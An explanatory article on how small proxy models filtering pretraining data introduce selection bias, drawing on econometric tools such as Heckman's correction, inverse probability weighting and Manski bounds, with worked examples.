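# Selection bias when weak models curate training data for stronger models

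## How weaker models choose training data

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a sample and its population, caused by how the sample was chosen. It enters the training of large language models when developers filter the text they collect. They score the text with a proxy model, keep part of it, and train the target model on that part. The proxy model is usually much smaller or weaker than the target model. If it underrates some kind of text, the target model may have little or none of that text to learn from.

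### Why developers filter, and why a small model does the scoring

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of the text comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Common Crawl, the public archive behind most large text collections, holds around 250 billion pages and adds three to five billion each month. Much of this is spam, boilerplate or copies, and every token takes computing time whether or not the model learns anything from it, so developers filter the data. They also filter to remove toxic text and test questions that would spoil later evaluations.

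Cost prevents developers from using a strong language model, the obvious choice, to decide which pages to keep. *LittleLearner* (2026), a study of models trained on primary-school material, estimates that it would cost about 46 million US dollars, at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash, to label all of FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages that holds only 1.3 trillion tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, calculates that even a classifier with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours to process the company's corpus.

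The usual solution is to have a strong model label a sample and train a small model to imitate the labels. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a 70-billion-parameter model graded 460,000 pages for educational value to build FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained on those grades then scored 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 GPU-hours. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to tag 23.6 billion documents by topic, type and quality. That took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 chips. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the training labels runs fifty times slower, so it would have taken most of a year on the same chips.

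Small models imitate larger ones unevenly, so a good average can hide a poor result on one kind of judgement. Essential AI measured agreement with labels from stronger models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a random sample, average agreement fell only from 0.74 for the large model to 0.71 for the small one. But in one category, whether text extraction had introduced errors into the page, it fell from 0.74 to 0.27. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a still smaller classifier, with 73 million parameters, that reads only the first 512 tokens of each page. Its accuracy dropped by 2.1% on how time-bound a page is and by 17.4% on what type of document it is, a judgement that requires the whole page.

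### One document's path through a pipeline

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the models' data pipeline in enough detail to trace what would happen to a single web page, such as a hobbyist's guide to repairing a mechanical clock.

The clock page starts in the candidate pool, which is all the data available before selection, in this case 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules first remove pages that come from blocklisted sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repeated phrases, or are not in English. This leaves 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then keeps only the most recent of any near-identical copies, such as copies of the clock page on three different sites, and reduces the pool to 9.7 billion.

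To score pages, the developers used fastText, a very small and fast type of classifier that relies on the words and short phrases in a text. One classifier sorts the page into one of 24 topics, and another gives it a quality score. The quality classifier was trained on two sets of examples. One set contained chatbot conversations, instructions, and answers from a forum for simple explanations, and the other contained ordinary web text. The hobbyist's page therefore scores higher the more its wording resembles a helpful answer.

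Once items have scores, curators need a rule for deciding which ones to use. Albalak and colleagues call this rule the selection mechanism and distinguish it from the utility function, which assigns the scores. The mechanism may be a threshold, random sampling weighted by the score, or a rule for how often to repeat an item. The Olmo 3 developers ranked the web pages within each topic and used a curve to convert each page's rank into a number of copies. Their example curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. The retained web pages, together with code, academic papers and other sources, made up a training set of 5.93 trillion tokens for target models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

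A larger and more recent case is Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a strong language model judged several hundred thousand documents, and the developers trained a small classifier on its judgments. They ran the classifier over 14.87 trillion tokens of English web text that had already been deduplicated and filtered by rules, and kept 6.69 trillion, or 45%. That is under 7% of the 100.8 trillion tokens of English text they had before deduplication. Most of the text was therefore removed before the classifier ran, and the rules can distort the sample too. The developers found that the usual rules removed a lot of good technical text, so they used separate filters for mathematics, code and science pages. They later tested the usual rules on the finished technical collections and found that the rules would have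 removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each.

### What the score measures

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A small model assigns each token in a document a probability given the tokens before it. For a document of n tokens, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model did as badly as if it had been guessing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The survey *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) notes that developers use perplexity as a stand-in for coherence and quality. But perplexity can be high either because the text is garbled or because it uses a style or notation that the small model has rarely seen, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

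A quality classifier, like the one in the Olmo 3 pipeline, learns to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web text, and the pipeline ranks the pool by the classifier's scores. Any difference between the two sets can affect the scores, even one unrelated to quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) analyzes a fastText classifier whose trusted set was question-and-answer text. The ordinary web text contained many well-written news articles, and the analysis suggests that the classifier had therefore learned to mark down news articles for their format.

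Some methods select individual tokens within documents. One approach computes a token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a separate reference model. Excess loss is large when the reference model predicts the token well and the training model does not yet, which suggests the training model can still learn from it. When both models predict a token badly, the difference is small and the method tends to drop the token, whether it is noise or just too hard for the reference model. A classifier can also score tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used one to remove medical content from a corpus in which only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. Removing whole documents would have either missed much of that content or discarded a lot of other text.

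Estimated influence is a prediction of how much training on one item would improve a model's result on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. To a first approximation, a single training step on the item with step size η changes the benchmark loss by −η ∇L(benchmark) · ∇L(item). Each ∇L is a gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises that loss fastest. When the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the item's loss also lowers the benchmark loss, so the item scores high. Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of compute, and Chen and Varoquaux describe a method called LESS that takes them from a smaller model and uses the resulting selection for larger models, even of other families. A related method that needs less compute ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*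 (2025) uses a fastText classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top tenth, because even this comparison would take too much compute for a full corpus.

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, the score can be a success rate: the proxy model attempts each problem several times and the developer counts the correct answers. Developers disagree about what to do with problems the proxy never solves. Mistral, when building its reasoning model Magistral, had an existing model try each problem 16 times and dropped those it never solved or solved too easily. It then trained a stronger model on the rest and used it to grade the whole original set again, which cut 501,000 problems to 38,000. *Magistral* (2025) explains that the first model alone would probably have thrown out many hard but valid problems as unsolvable. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) takes the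 opposite approach, first keeping only problems that an 8-billion-parameter model fails on all four attempts. A stronger model then removes those that seem to have no reachable answer.

### Single items and whole datasets

All these scores apply to single items. Developers also use small models to choose between whole datasets. They train one copy of the small model on each candidate dataset, rather than having it grade the data, and then train the target model on the dataset whose copy performed best. Olmo 3's developers used this method to set the proportions of topics and sources. They trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and solved for the best mixture under a limit on how much data could be repeated.

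Scoring individual documents and comparing datasets with small training runs go wrong in different ways. Scores can be wrong for one kind of document and right for the rest. A small training run tests a whole dataset at once, and the datasets may rank differently when a larger model is trained on them. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking can change even when the model size stays the same. A model with 125 million parameters did better on one of two versions of a web corpus at one learning rate (the size of the training steps) and better on the other at a slightly higher rate. Many developers combine the two practices. Reflection's developers, for example, used a classifier to rank documents and a series of training runs to decide how far down the ranking to go.

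### The vocabulary of sampling

A few terms from the statistical study of nonrandom samples also apply to filtering training data. An item's retention probability, written π, is the chance that it passes from the candidate pool into the training set. Suppose a pool has 900 edited articles and 100 forum threads, and a filter keeps 440 articles and 10 threads. Then π is about 0.49 for articles and 0.10 for threads, and threads fall from 10% of the pool to 2.2% of the training set.

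The pool of candidate documents also limits what a filter can select. When Yandex's engineers looked up web pages that would have helped their model answer factual test questions, 35% were in the final training set and 24% had been in the raw corpus until a filter discarded them. The other 41% had never been in the raw corpus, so no change to the filter could have recovered them.

Overlap is the condition that every kind of item has some chance of being kept. The condition holds for the threads because ten of the hundred survived, and an analyst who knows that π is 0.10 can weight each survivor by ten. If the filter had removed all hundred, no reweighting of the retained set could recover them. Strict thresholds put overlap at risk because an item below the threshold has no chance of being kept.

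The last distinction is whether selection depends only on recorded features. Under selection on observables it does, so once those features are held fixed, retention is unrelated to the outcome of interest, such as how much an item would teach the target model. Under selection on unobservables, retention is still related to the outcome after those features are held fixed, because it also depended on the outcome itself or on unrecorded causes of it. The same filter can produce either kind of selection, depending on what data someone has. A developer who stores every document's score, including those of rejected documents, knows exactly what drove the decision, while an outsider who downloads only the retained documents, with their topics and lengths but no scores, doesn't know this.

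### Two references for curation bias

Filtering is meant to change the distribution of the data. Albalak and colleagues describe its purpose as making desirable regions of the data denser and undesirable ones sparser, so a difference between the pool and the retained set is not a fault in itself. Curation bias is a systematic difference between the retained data and a reference, so the term is meaningful only when the reference is specified.

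One way to measure selection bias is to compare the selected data with the full pool and see which topics, dialects or formats shrink, and by how much. Anyone with access to both the pool and the selected data can do this. A filter that removes only spam is heavily biased by this standard, but that bias need not be a problem.

The second standard is the selection that would serve the target model best. A random draw from the pool has no bias by the first standard but may be heavily biased by this one. The best selection is also much harder to observe, since finding it would mean training the target model on many alternatives, and it probably changes as the target grows. In Reflection's tests, the best cut was the top three of twenty quality bands for the smallest models and the top six for the largest. Beam was to be much larger than any of them, so the developers extrapolated and kept the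 top nine. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) goes further and concludes that with enough computing power and limited data, no existing filter is likely to beat unfiltered Common Crawl. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in the best threshold after accounting for noise between training runs.

Yandex's engineers came close to measuring bias of the second kind directly. They trained classifiers of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on the same labels. The two reached similar accuracy but ranked documents differently, especially those the larger classifier scored highest. Adding those documents to the training data produced the most consistent benchmark gains, so the engineers concluded that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable text. They now run cheap, permissive filters first and use the 8-billion-parameter classifier only on the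 roughly 5% of the corpus that passes. They estimate that this retains about 95% of the relevant documents at less than a tenth of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything.

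## What econometrics says about selected samples

Yandex's engineers could tell that their small classifier had rejected valuable text because they still had the text and a larger classifier to grade it. Economists faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and people decide whether to work partly based on the wage they can get. The recorded wages are therefore a poor estimate of what everyone else would earn.

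Winship and Mare (1992) review many cases of this kind in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*. In studies of students within colleges, scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, were weak predictors of who would graduate. The scores predicted graduation well when analysts also modelled which students applied, were admitted and enrolled. Research on criminal sentencing has the same difficulty, because a convicted person has already passed through arrest, prosecution and trial. A web page in a training set has passed through similar stages, so an audit that starts with the pages reaching the last classifier is using a selected sample.

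### Heckman's two equations

James Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979) gave the problem its standard form. It treats selection as an omitted-variable problem, because a regression on a selected sample leaves out a term that it should contain. The model has one equation for the outcome and one for selection.

The outcome equation is y = xβ + u, where y is the outcome, x is a set of recorded features, β is the vector of their effects, and u is everything else that affects the outcome. The term u has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The selection equation is d = zγ + v, and an item enters the sample when d is above zero. Here z is the set of recorded features that affect selection, γ is the vector of their effects, and v is the unrecorded part of selection, which has a standard normal distribution. The correlation between u and v is ρ.

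In data filtering, y could be how much the target model would learn from a document, and d the distance between the proxy model's score and the cut-off. Then u is the part of the document's value that the recorded features don't explain, and v is the part of its score that they don't explain. If the proxy model responds to some real but unrecorded merit, ρ is positive.

The bias follows in three steps. Write c for zγ, so that the filter keeps an item when v is greater than −c. This happens with probability Φ(c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average outcome among kept items with given features is

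E[y | kept] = xβ + E[u | v > −c].

The last term is the one that an ordinary regression omits. Heckman's model assumes that u and v are jointly normal, so u can be split into a part proportional to v and a remainder e that is independent of v: u = ρσv + e. The remainder averages zero whatever the filter does, which leaves

E[u | v > −c] = ρσ · E[v | v > −c].

It remains to find the average of a standard normal variable above a cut-off. The normal density φ has the property that the integral of vφ(v) from −c upwards equals φ(c). Dividing by the probability of being above the cut-off gives λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c), which statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio. The full result is

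E[y | kept] = xβ + ρσλ(c).

With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a filter that keeps 30% of items has c = −0.52 and φ(c) = 0.348, so λ is 0.348/0.30 = 1.16 and the bias is 0.58. The kept items are on average 0.58 standard deviations better than items with the same features in the pool. If the filter keeps 10%, λ rises to 1.75 and the bias to 0.88. If it keeps 90%, the bias is 0.10.

If the filter kept the same fraction of each kind of text, the bias would raise all averages equally and comparisons between kinds would still be correct, but the fractions usually differ. Suppose edited articles and forum threads are equally valuable on average, and the filter keeps half of the articles and a tenth of the threads. The retained articles then overstate the average value of all articles by 0.40, and the retained threads overstate that of all threads by 0.88. Someone who studied only the retained data would conclude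 that threads are worth 0.48 more than articles, when the difference comes entirely from the stricter filtering of threads. Winship and Mare note that selection can bias an estimated effect in either direction.

### What Heckman's correction requires

Heckman's correction has two steps. The analyst first fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which items entered the sample, and uses it to calculate λ for each selected item. The analyst then regresses the outcome on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and a value clearly different from zero suggests selection on unobservables.

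The first step needs the features of the items that were left out. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) illustrates this with college applicants. Only applicants who attended college have college results, but every applicant has an SAT score on record, so an analyst can model attendance and then correct for selection. Someone who downloads a finished training set has no record of the rejected documents, so they cannot take the first step.

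The correction also needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether an item is kept but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Mai and Wu (2023) explain in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* that λ is close to a linear function of the features in z over a wide range of values. If every feature in z is also in x, the regression can hardly distinguish λ from x, and its estimates become unstable. A text filter might have an instrument by accident. For example, if a developer raised the threshold halfway through a randomly ordered crawl, a page's position in the crawl would affect whether it was kept but not its value.

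Normally distributed errors are a third requirement, and this one matters more as filters get stricter. Winship and Mare summarise analyses of the bias that arises when an analyst estimates an average by assuming normal errors and the errors are not normal. The bias was minimal when 75% of the sample was complete, and substantial in almost all cases when less than half was complete. The classifier for Reflection's Beam model kept 45% of the tokens it scored, which is already less than half, and many filters keep less.

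Some job-training programmes assigned people at random, so researchers could check selection corrections against experimental results. Winship and Mare report that Heckman-type estimates from non-random data came closer to those results than ordinary regression did, but were often far off and changed with the variables in the selection equation. The samples were small, so the comparison is not conclusive. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, wrote that the normal model does not solve the selection problem but "trades one set of assumptions for another". Versions of the correction for neural networks don't require the outcome equation to be linear, but they still need a source of information about the missing outcomes.

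### Missing data and inverse probability weighting

Statisticians treat selected samples as a missing-data problem. They classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing, using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976.

Data are missing completely at random when retention is unrelated to the item, as when a developer keeps a random tenth of all pages. Statisticians use "missing at random" for selection on observables, where retention depends only on recorded features, and "missing not at random" for selection on unobservables. If a developer kept a random half of the science pages and a random tenth of the sports pages, the data would be missing at random.

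Despite its name, "missing at random" allows retention rates to differ enormously between topics. It is also a much stronger assumption than it sounds, and Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that it is rarely credible for non-experimental data. Scientists agree that it holds in an ideal randomised experiment, where random assignment makes it true by design.

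When the retention probabilities are known, an analyst can recover the pool from the sample without assuming normal errors. Let p(t) be the share of the pool that consists of item t, let π(t) be the chance that the filter keeps it, and let π̄ be the share of the whole pool that the filter keeps. By Bayes' rule, the item's share of the retained data is

p(t | kept) = p(t) π(t) / π̄.

Rearranging gives p(t) = p(t | kept) · π̄/π(t). Since π̄ is the same for every item, weighting each retained item by 1/π(t) is enough. This is called inverse probability weighting. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) shows that with these weights, the expected error of any fixed model on the sample equals its true error on the population. The proof depends on the overlap condition.

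In practice, the analyst has to estimate π. If selection does not depend on the outcome, the analyst can count how many items of each kind were in the pool and how many survived. Items with many numerical features are rarely identical, so Cortes and colleagues group similar items into clusters and assume that every item in a cluster had the same chance of being selected. For a broad family of learning methods, they also derive a limit on how much harm errors in the estimated weights can do. The limit grows with the square of the largest weight. If the lowest retention rate falls from 20% to 2%, the largest weight rises from 5 to 50 and the limit becomes a hundred times looser, even before accounting for the rarity of the items. Large weights can also let a few items dominate the result.

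Cortes and colleagues tested the method on nine regression datasets. They removed points by a rule that depended only on the features, which is the favourable case, and then trained a model with different weights. The true weights reduced the error on all nine datasets, as did weights estimated by clustering. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the average features of the sample match those of the population, gave a larger error than no weighting on four of the nine. A typical user should expect smaller gains than the true weights gave here, because the experimenters tried ten removal rules for each dataset and picked the one that left the most bias to correct.

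### Selection on the next token

A language model learns the probability of a continuation y given the preceding text x. If a filter chose which texts to keep based on x alone, some openings would appear less often in the training data, but the continuations after each opening would keep their original proportions, so p(y | x, kept) would equal p(y | x). Winship and Mare describe a similar case in regression, where a sample that leaves out highly educated people still gives a correct estimate of how schooling affects the income of the others, as long as each extra year has the same effect.

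Document filters score the whole text, continuation included. From the model's point of view they select on the outcome, and the proportions change:

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) π(x, y) / Σ p(y′ | x) π(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations y′.

Suppose a standard phrase, A, follows an opening 90% of the time, and a dialect phrase, B, follows it the other 10%. The filter keeps 80% of the texts with A and 20% of those with B. Out of every 100 texts, it keeps 72 with A and 2 with B, so B's share falls from 10% to 2/74, or 2.7%. A target model that fits the retained data perfectly will give B a probability of 2.7%, and collecting more text through the same filter will not change that.

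The filter kept B at a quarter of the rate for A, so the odds of B against A fell by a factor of four, from 1:9 to 1:36. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a filter ten times stricter, with rates of 8% and 2%, would also leave B at 2.7%.

Real documents contain thousands of tokens, and a filter judges all of them at once. The same rule applies token by token. Let h be the average chance of survival for all documents that start with a given stretch of text. Then

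p(token | text so far, kept) = p(token | text so far) · h(text so far + token) / h(text so far).

Filtering multiplies each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the document's chance of being kept. Factors close to 1 can still compound into a large effect. If ten dialect words each reduce the chance by a tenth, a document that uses all ten is about 35% as likely to be kept as it would be without them.

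Under a perplexity filter, a token to which the proxy assigns a low probability raises the document's perplexity and so tends to lower h. The formula therefore implies that the retained data underrepresent the continuations that the proxy predicts badly, including correct steps that a stronger model could have learned to predict.

Weighting repairs the two-phrase example if the retention rates are known. Each surviving text with B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each with A gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 2 texts with B then count as 10 and the 72 with A as 90, which restores the original proportions. Weighting would not work if the filter had removed every text with B, because none would be left to weight.

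Weights based on the wrong categories fail too. Suppose an analyst knows only the retention rate for each topic, and A and B belong to the same topic. Every text in the topic then gets the same weight, 1/0.74, and B stays at 2.7%. The categories have to separate texts that the filter treated differently, and an analyst who does not suspect that the filter penalises dialect has no reason to separate texts by dialect.

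### Bounds without assumptions

Manski asked what can be learned from a selected sample without assuming anything about why items are missing. The overall frequency of B equals its frequency among kept texts times the share kept, plus its frequency among discarded texts times the share discarded. The analyst can observe everything except the frequency of B among the discarded texts, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives a lower bound on the overall frequency, and setting it to 1 gives an upper bound.

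Manski's 1988 paper uses the example of a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the overall rate would be 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them had, it would be 63 out of 106, or 59%. The true rate is between these bounds, whatever made the men hard to find. The distance between the bounds always equals the missing share.

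For the dialect phrase, the retained texts with B make up 2% of the pool and the discarded texts make up 26%, so B's true frequency is between 2% and 28%. Narrower bounds would require further assumptions. An outsider needs both the retained data and the overall discard rate to calculate these bounds, but developers do not always publish the discard rate. Retained data provide very little information about the pool when the filter has removed most of it. The stricter filter, with rates of 8% and 2%, produced exactly the same distortion, but it discards 92.6% of the texts, so the bounds run from 0.2% to 92.8%.

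The same reasoning works for graded outcomes. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width of the range of possible averages on a scale with M levels as (M − 1) times the missing share. If a filter discarded 55% of documents ungraded, the average grade for all documents on a five-level scale could lie anywhere in a range 2.2 points wide, out of a possible 4.

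A larger sample from the same source reduces chance variation but does not narrow these bounds, because the same proportion of items is still missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this line of research, therefore treats chance variation and missing data as separate problems. It also rejects the older view that a quantity is either known exactly or not known at all, since a range can be informative.

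Comparisons between groups are especially uncertain, because the uncertainties about each group add up. In the Minneapolis study, the bounds for women were 10% and 65%. The difference between men and women could therefore be anywhere from 45 percentage points in the women's favour to 50 in the men's, so it is unclear from the data which group did better. Someone comparing two dialects or two topics in a heavily filtered corpus faces the same problem. Averages of quantities without a natural limit are even more uncertain, because the unseen values could be arbitrarily large. The reduction in a target model's loss from one document has no obvious limit, but an analyst could still bound the share of documents that reduce the loss by more than a chosen amount.

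Even ranges this wide can expose a bad correction. If an elaborate model of the filter put B's original frequency at 35%, the model would have to be wrong, because the upper bound is 28%. Many researchers have nonetheless found such ranges too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar calculation in the 1950s, later dismissed it for that reason.

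### Why strict thresholds magnify small errors

The examples so far took the retention rates as given. In practice, a threshold on a score produces them, and how much they differ between groups depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

Suppose a proxy model scores each item as its true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and standard normal. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. A rare group of items has the same distribution of value as the rest, but the proxy also subtracts 1 point from the score of every item in the group. A filter that keeps items scoring above t keeps a share 1 − Φ(t/√2) of ordinary items and 1 − Φ((t + 1)/√2) of the group.

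| Ordinary items kept | Group items kept | Group rate relative to ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 24% | 48% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 12% |

The scoring error is the same in every row, but the group loses a fifth of its representation at a lenient threshold and more than three quarters at a threshold that keeps 10%. The loss grows because a normal distribution thins out faster and faster towards its tail, so moving the same distance outwards removes a larger fraction of what remains.

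When a filter applies a small penalty to a group's scores, the fraction of the group's otherwise passing items that it rejects is roughly the inverse Mills ratio, λ, times the penalty in standard deviations of the score. Few audits of a classifier would detect a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations, but with it the group loses about 8% of those items when the filter keeps half of everything, 16% when it keeps a tenth, and 24% when it keeps a hundredth. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed. If scores had an exponential tail, a given penalty would remove the same fraction at every strict threshold, so a developer would need to check the actual distribution of scores before applying the figures.

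Inspecting the group's surviving items would not reveal the problem. With the threshold that keeps 10% of ordinary items, the retained ordinary items average 1.24 in value and the retained group items average 1.67. A developer who sampled both would find the group's text better and might conclude that the filter was treating the group well.

An ordinary item at the threshold has an expected value of 0.91 to the target model, while a group item at the threshold has an expected value of 1.41. The filter is therefore discarding group items that are worth more than some of the ordinary items it keeps. Lowering the group's threshold by one point would raise the average value of a training set of the same size. In this case, the bias is a fault by both standards for curation bias.

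A fixed threshold also limits what weighting can do. Even if the developer has stored every score, each retained document has a weight of 1, and no retained documents with similar scores can represent the rejected ones. To use weighting, the developer has to group documents by some other feature, such as dialect, and assume that the high-scoring members of each group can represent the low-scoring ones. That assumption fails in the worked example because the retained documents are far better than the group as a whole.

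### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Unlike Heckman's economist, who cannot look up the wages of people who have no job, a curator still has the discarded documents, or at least had them when the filter ran. How much this helps depends on the question being asked.

A curator who wants to know how often people write B after a certain opening has no missing data problem, because the candidate pool includes the rejected texts. The curator can calculate the retention rate for B by counting texts in the pool and in the retained set, even though the filter selected on the continuation. Cortes and colleagues could use counts to estimate weights only when selection ignored the label, because the unselected points in their setting had no labels. In language modelling, the continuation serves as the label, and the rejected texts contain it. The curator can also put some of those texts back,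 which is better than weighting because it works even when π is zero. The 2% to 28% bounds apply to an outsider who has only the published dataset.

The text of a rejected document is not enough to show what the target model would learn from it, and nobody can observe that without training on the document. The curator is in some ways worse off than the economist, who sees a separate wage for each person who works. A training run on millions of documents gives a loss curve and benchmark results for the whole collection, which do not show how much each document contributed. Influence estimates are meant to measure that contribution, but when a weaker model supplies them, they may share the errors of the filter they are supposed to check.

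A document's teaching value is also less stable than a wage. It depends on what else the curator keeps, because the tenth explanation of a theorem adds less than the first. It depends on the target model too, because a text that is too hard for a small model may be useful to a large one. Neither dependence fits easily into Heckman's outcome equation, which gives each item its own outcome.

A closer match is the problem of estimating a treatment effect, the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. Manski (1988) warns that researchers often confuse this with the selection problem. In the selection problem, the outcome exists but the researcher sees it only for some items, whereas estimating a treatment effect requires an outcome under an alternative that did not take place. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt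 and colleagues (2026) apply the treatment-effect framework to language models, with the proportions of the data mixture as the treatment and the trained model's performance as the outcome. They give toxicity filters that may disproportionately remove dialect text as an example of how curation introduces selection bias, and they note that retraining a full model for every candidate mixture is often infeasible.

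The bias term ρσλ is an error for an economist, who wants to learn about the whole population, but a curator who wants valuable documents tries to make it large. With ρ = 0.5, a filter that keeps a tenth of the pool raises the average value of the data by 0.88 standard deviations. A filter with ρ = 0 would be unbiased in Heckman's sense but no better than random selection. Restoring the pool's original proportions would remove the gain along with any distortion, which is one reason the unbiased sample is not always the best one to learn from. The term does harm when someone uses the retained data to draw conclusions about the pool, or when the proxy's scores track value less well for some kinds of text than for others.

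A developer curating training data has one great advantage over an economist, control of the selection rule. Economists often study people who decide for themselves whether to take a job, often for reasons that no survey records. A developer can keep a few documents by lottery, regardless of their scores. Every kind of text would then have a known, nonzero probability of being kept, and the lottery would be an instrument by construction. The developer would still have to train on the low-scoring documents to find out what they are worth.

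## When deliberate selection helps a learner

Inverse probability weighting restores the pool's proportions, but leaving the bias in may produce a better model. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) proved in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* that training on a biased selection can produce a more accurate model than training on a weighted selection of the same size. Sometimes the model trained on the biased selection is also more accurate than one trained on the whole pool.

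In their setting, a developer has N unlabelled items and can label only some of them. A proxy model, which they call a surrogate, predicts each item's label. The developer uses the item's features and predicted label to set its retention probability π and weight w, then samples the items, labels those retained and trains the target model to minimise the weighted loss. The scheme is unbiased if w = 1/π, which is inverse probability weighting, but biased if w = 1 for every retained item, which amounts to ordinary training on filtered data.

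### Why weighting can waste good data

Training a model means finding the parameter values with the lowest average loss. Chance differences between samples shift those values, and the size of the shift depends on the curvature of the expected loss. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, noise in the data moves the minimum only slightly. If the loss is nearly flat there, the same noise moves it a long way. For a model with one parameter and no weights, the expected squared error of the fitted value is roughly

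V / (nC²),

where n is the number of retained items, C is the average curvature of their losses, and V is the average squared slope of their losses at the best parameter value. Weighting by 1/π holds the expected curvature at the pool's value, whatever the developer selects. Without weights, the developer can raise it by choosing the right items.

When a model fits a straight line through the origin, where y is θx plus noise, items with x far from zero have high curvature, because a small change in θ moves their predictions a lot. Suppose the values of x lie evenly between −1 and 1 and the developer can label a tenth of the items. Labelling a random tenth gives 10 times the squared error of labelling everything, the best weighted scheme gives 7.5 times, and keeping the tenth furthest from zero without weights gives 3.7 times. The weighted scheme also favours items far from zero, but it gives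 them less weight, which wastes the most informative data. In a more extreme example from the same work, most values of x are close to 1 in size and a few are as large as 10. When the retained fraction is very small, the best weighted scheme has over 30 times the error of biased selection without weights.

These results hold only if the retained data has the same best parameters as the pool. The straight-line example meets this condition because one line fits every value of x and the selection does not use y. If the true relationship were curved, the best line for the extreme items would differ from the best line for the pool, and collecting more data would not remove the error. Document filters can also change the best parameters, as did the one that cut a dialect phrase from 10% to 2.7% of continuations.

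### How a selection can beat the full sample

In the straight-line example, the full sample is still best. Kolossov and colleagues show that this always holds for a family of models that includes logistic regression, as long as the model describes the data correctly. Selection can beat the full sample when the model is wrong about some aspect of the data, such as how noisy different items are.

Discarding noisy measurements can make an average more accurate. If 90 of 100 measurements of one quantity have an error variance of 1 and the other 10 have an error variance of 25, the mean of all 100 has a variance of (90 + 250)/100² = 0.034. The mean of the 90 good measurements has a variance of 1/90 = 0.011, about a third as much. Under the general criterion that Kolossov and colleagues derive, dropping a few items helps if their error variance is more than twice the average, provided all items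 have the same curvature.

Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance would do very slightly better than dropping the bad ones. Additional data never hurt a learner that weights them optimally. Selection helps here because ordinary training weights every item equally, and a filter crudely corrects that.

### Hard examples or easy ones

The best selection rule also depends on how much data the developer keeps. Leverage, a standard measure in regression, measures how unusual an item is compared with the rest of the data. It equals xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x is the item's list of features and X is the table of features for all items. The best unweighted rule instead compares each item with the other retained items, so an item's score changes as the retained set shrinks. When Kolossov and colleagues kept only a small fraction of a toy dataset, this rule selected a more varied set than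 a fixed score did, which selected hard items that resembled each other. Most quality filters use a fixed score and change only the threshold.

Whether to prefer hard or easy examples depends on how much data there is. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, trained on examples labelled by another perceptron. An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the two classes. Keeping the hard examples works better when data are plentiful, because they show exactly where the boundary runs, but a learner with little data still needs to find the boundary's rough position and does better with easy examples. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

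In theory, the gain can be large. With randomly chosen examples, the perceptron's error falls in inverse proportion to the size of the training set. The error falls at least exponentially if the scores are accurate and the filter becomes stricter as the pool grows.

Kolossov and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with logistic regression. Preferring easy items generally worked better with 6,870 items and 3,000 features than with 34,345 items and 932 features. Preferring hard items was more often best when the model did not describe the data correctly.

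### How good the proxy has to be

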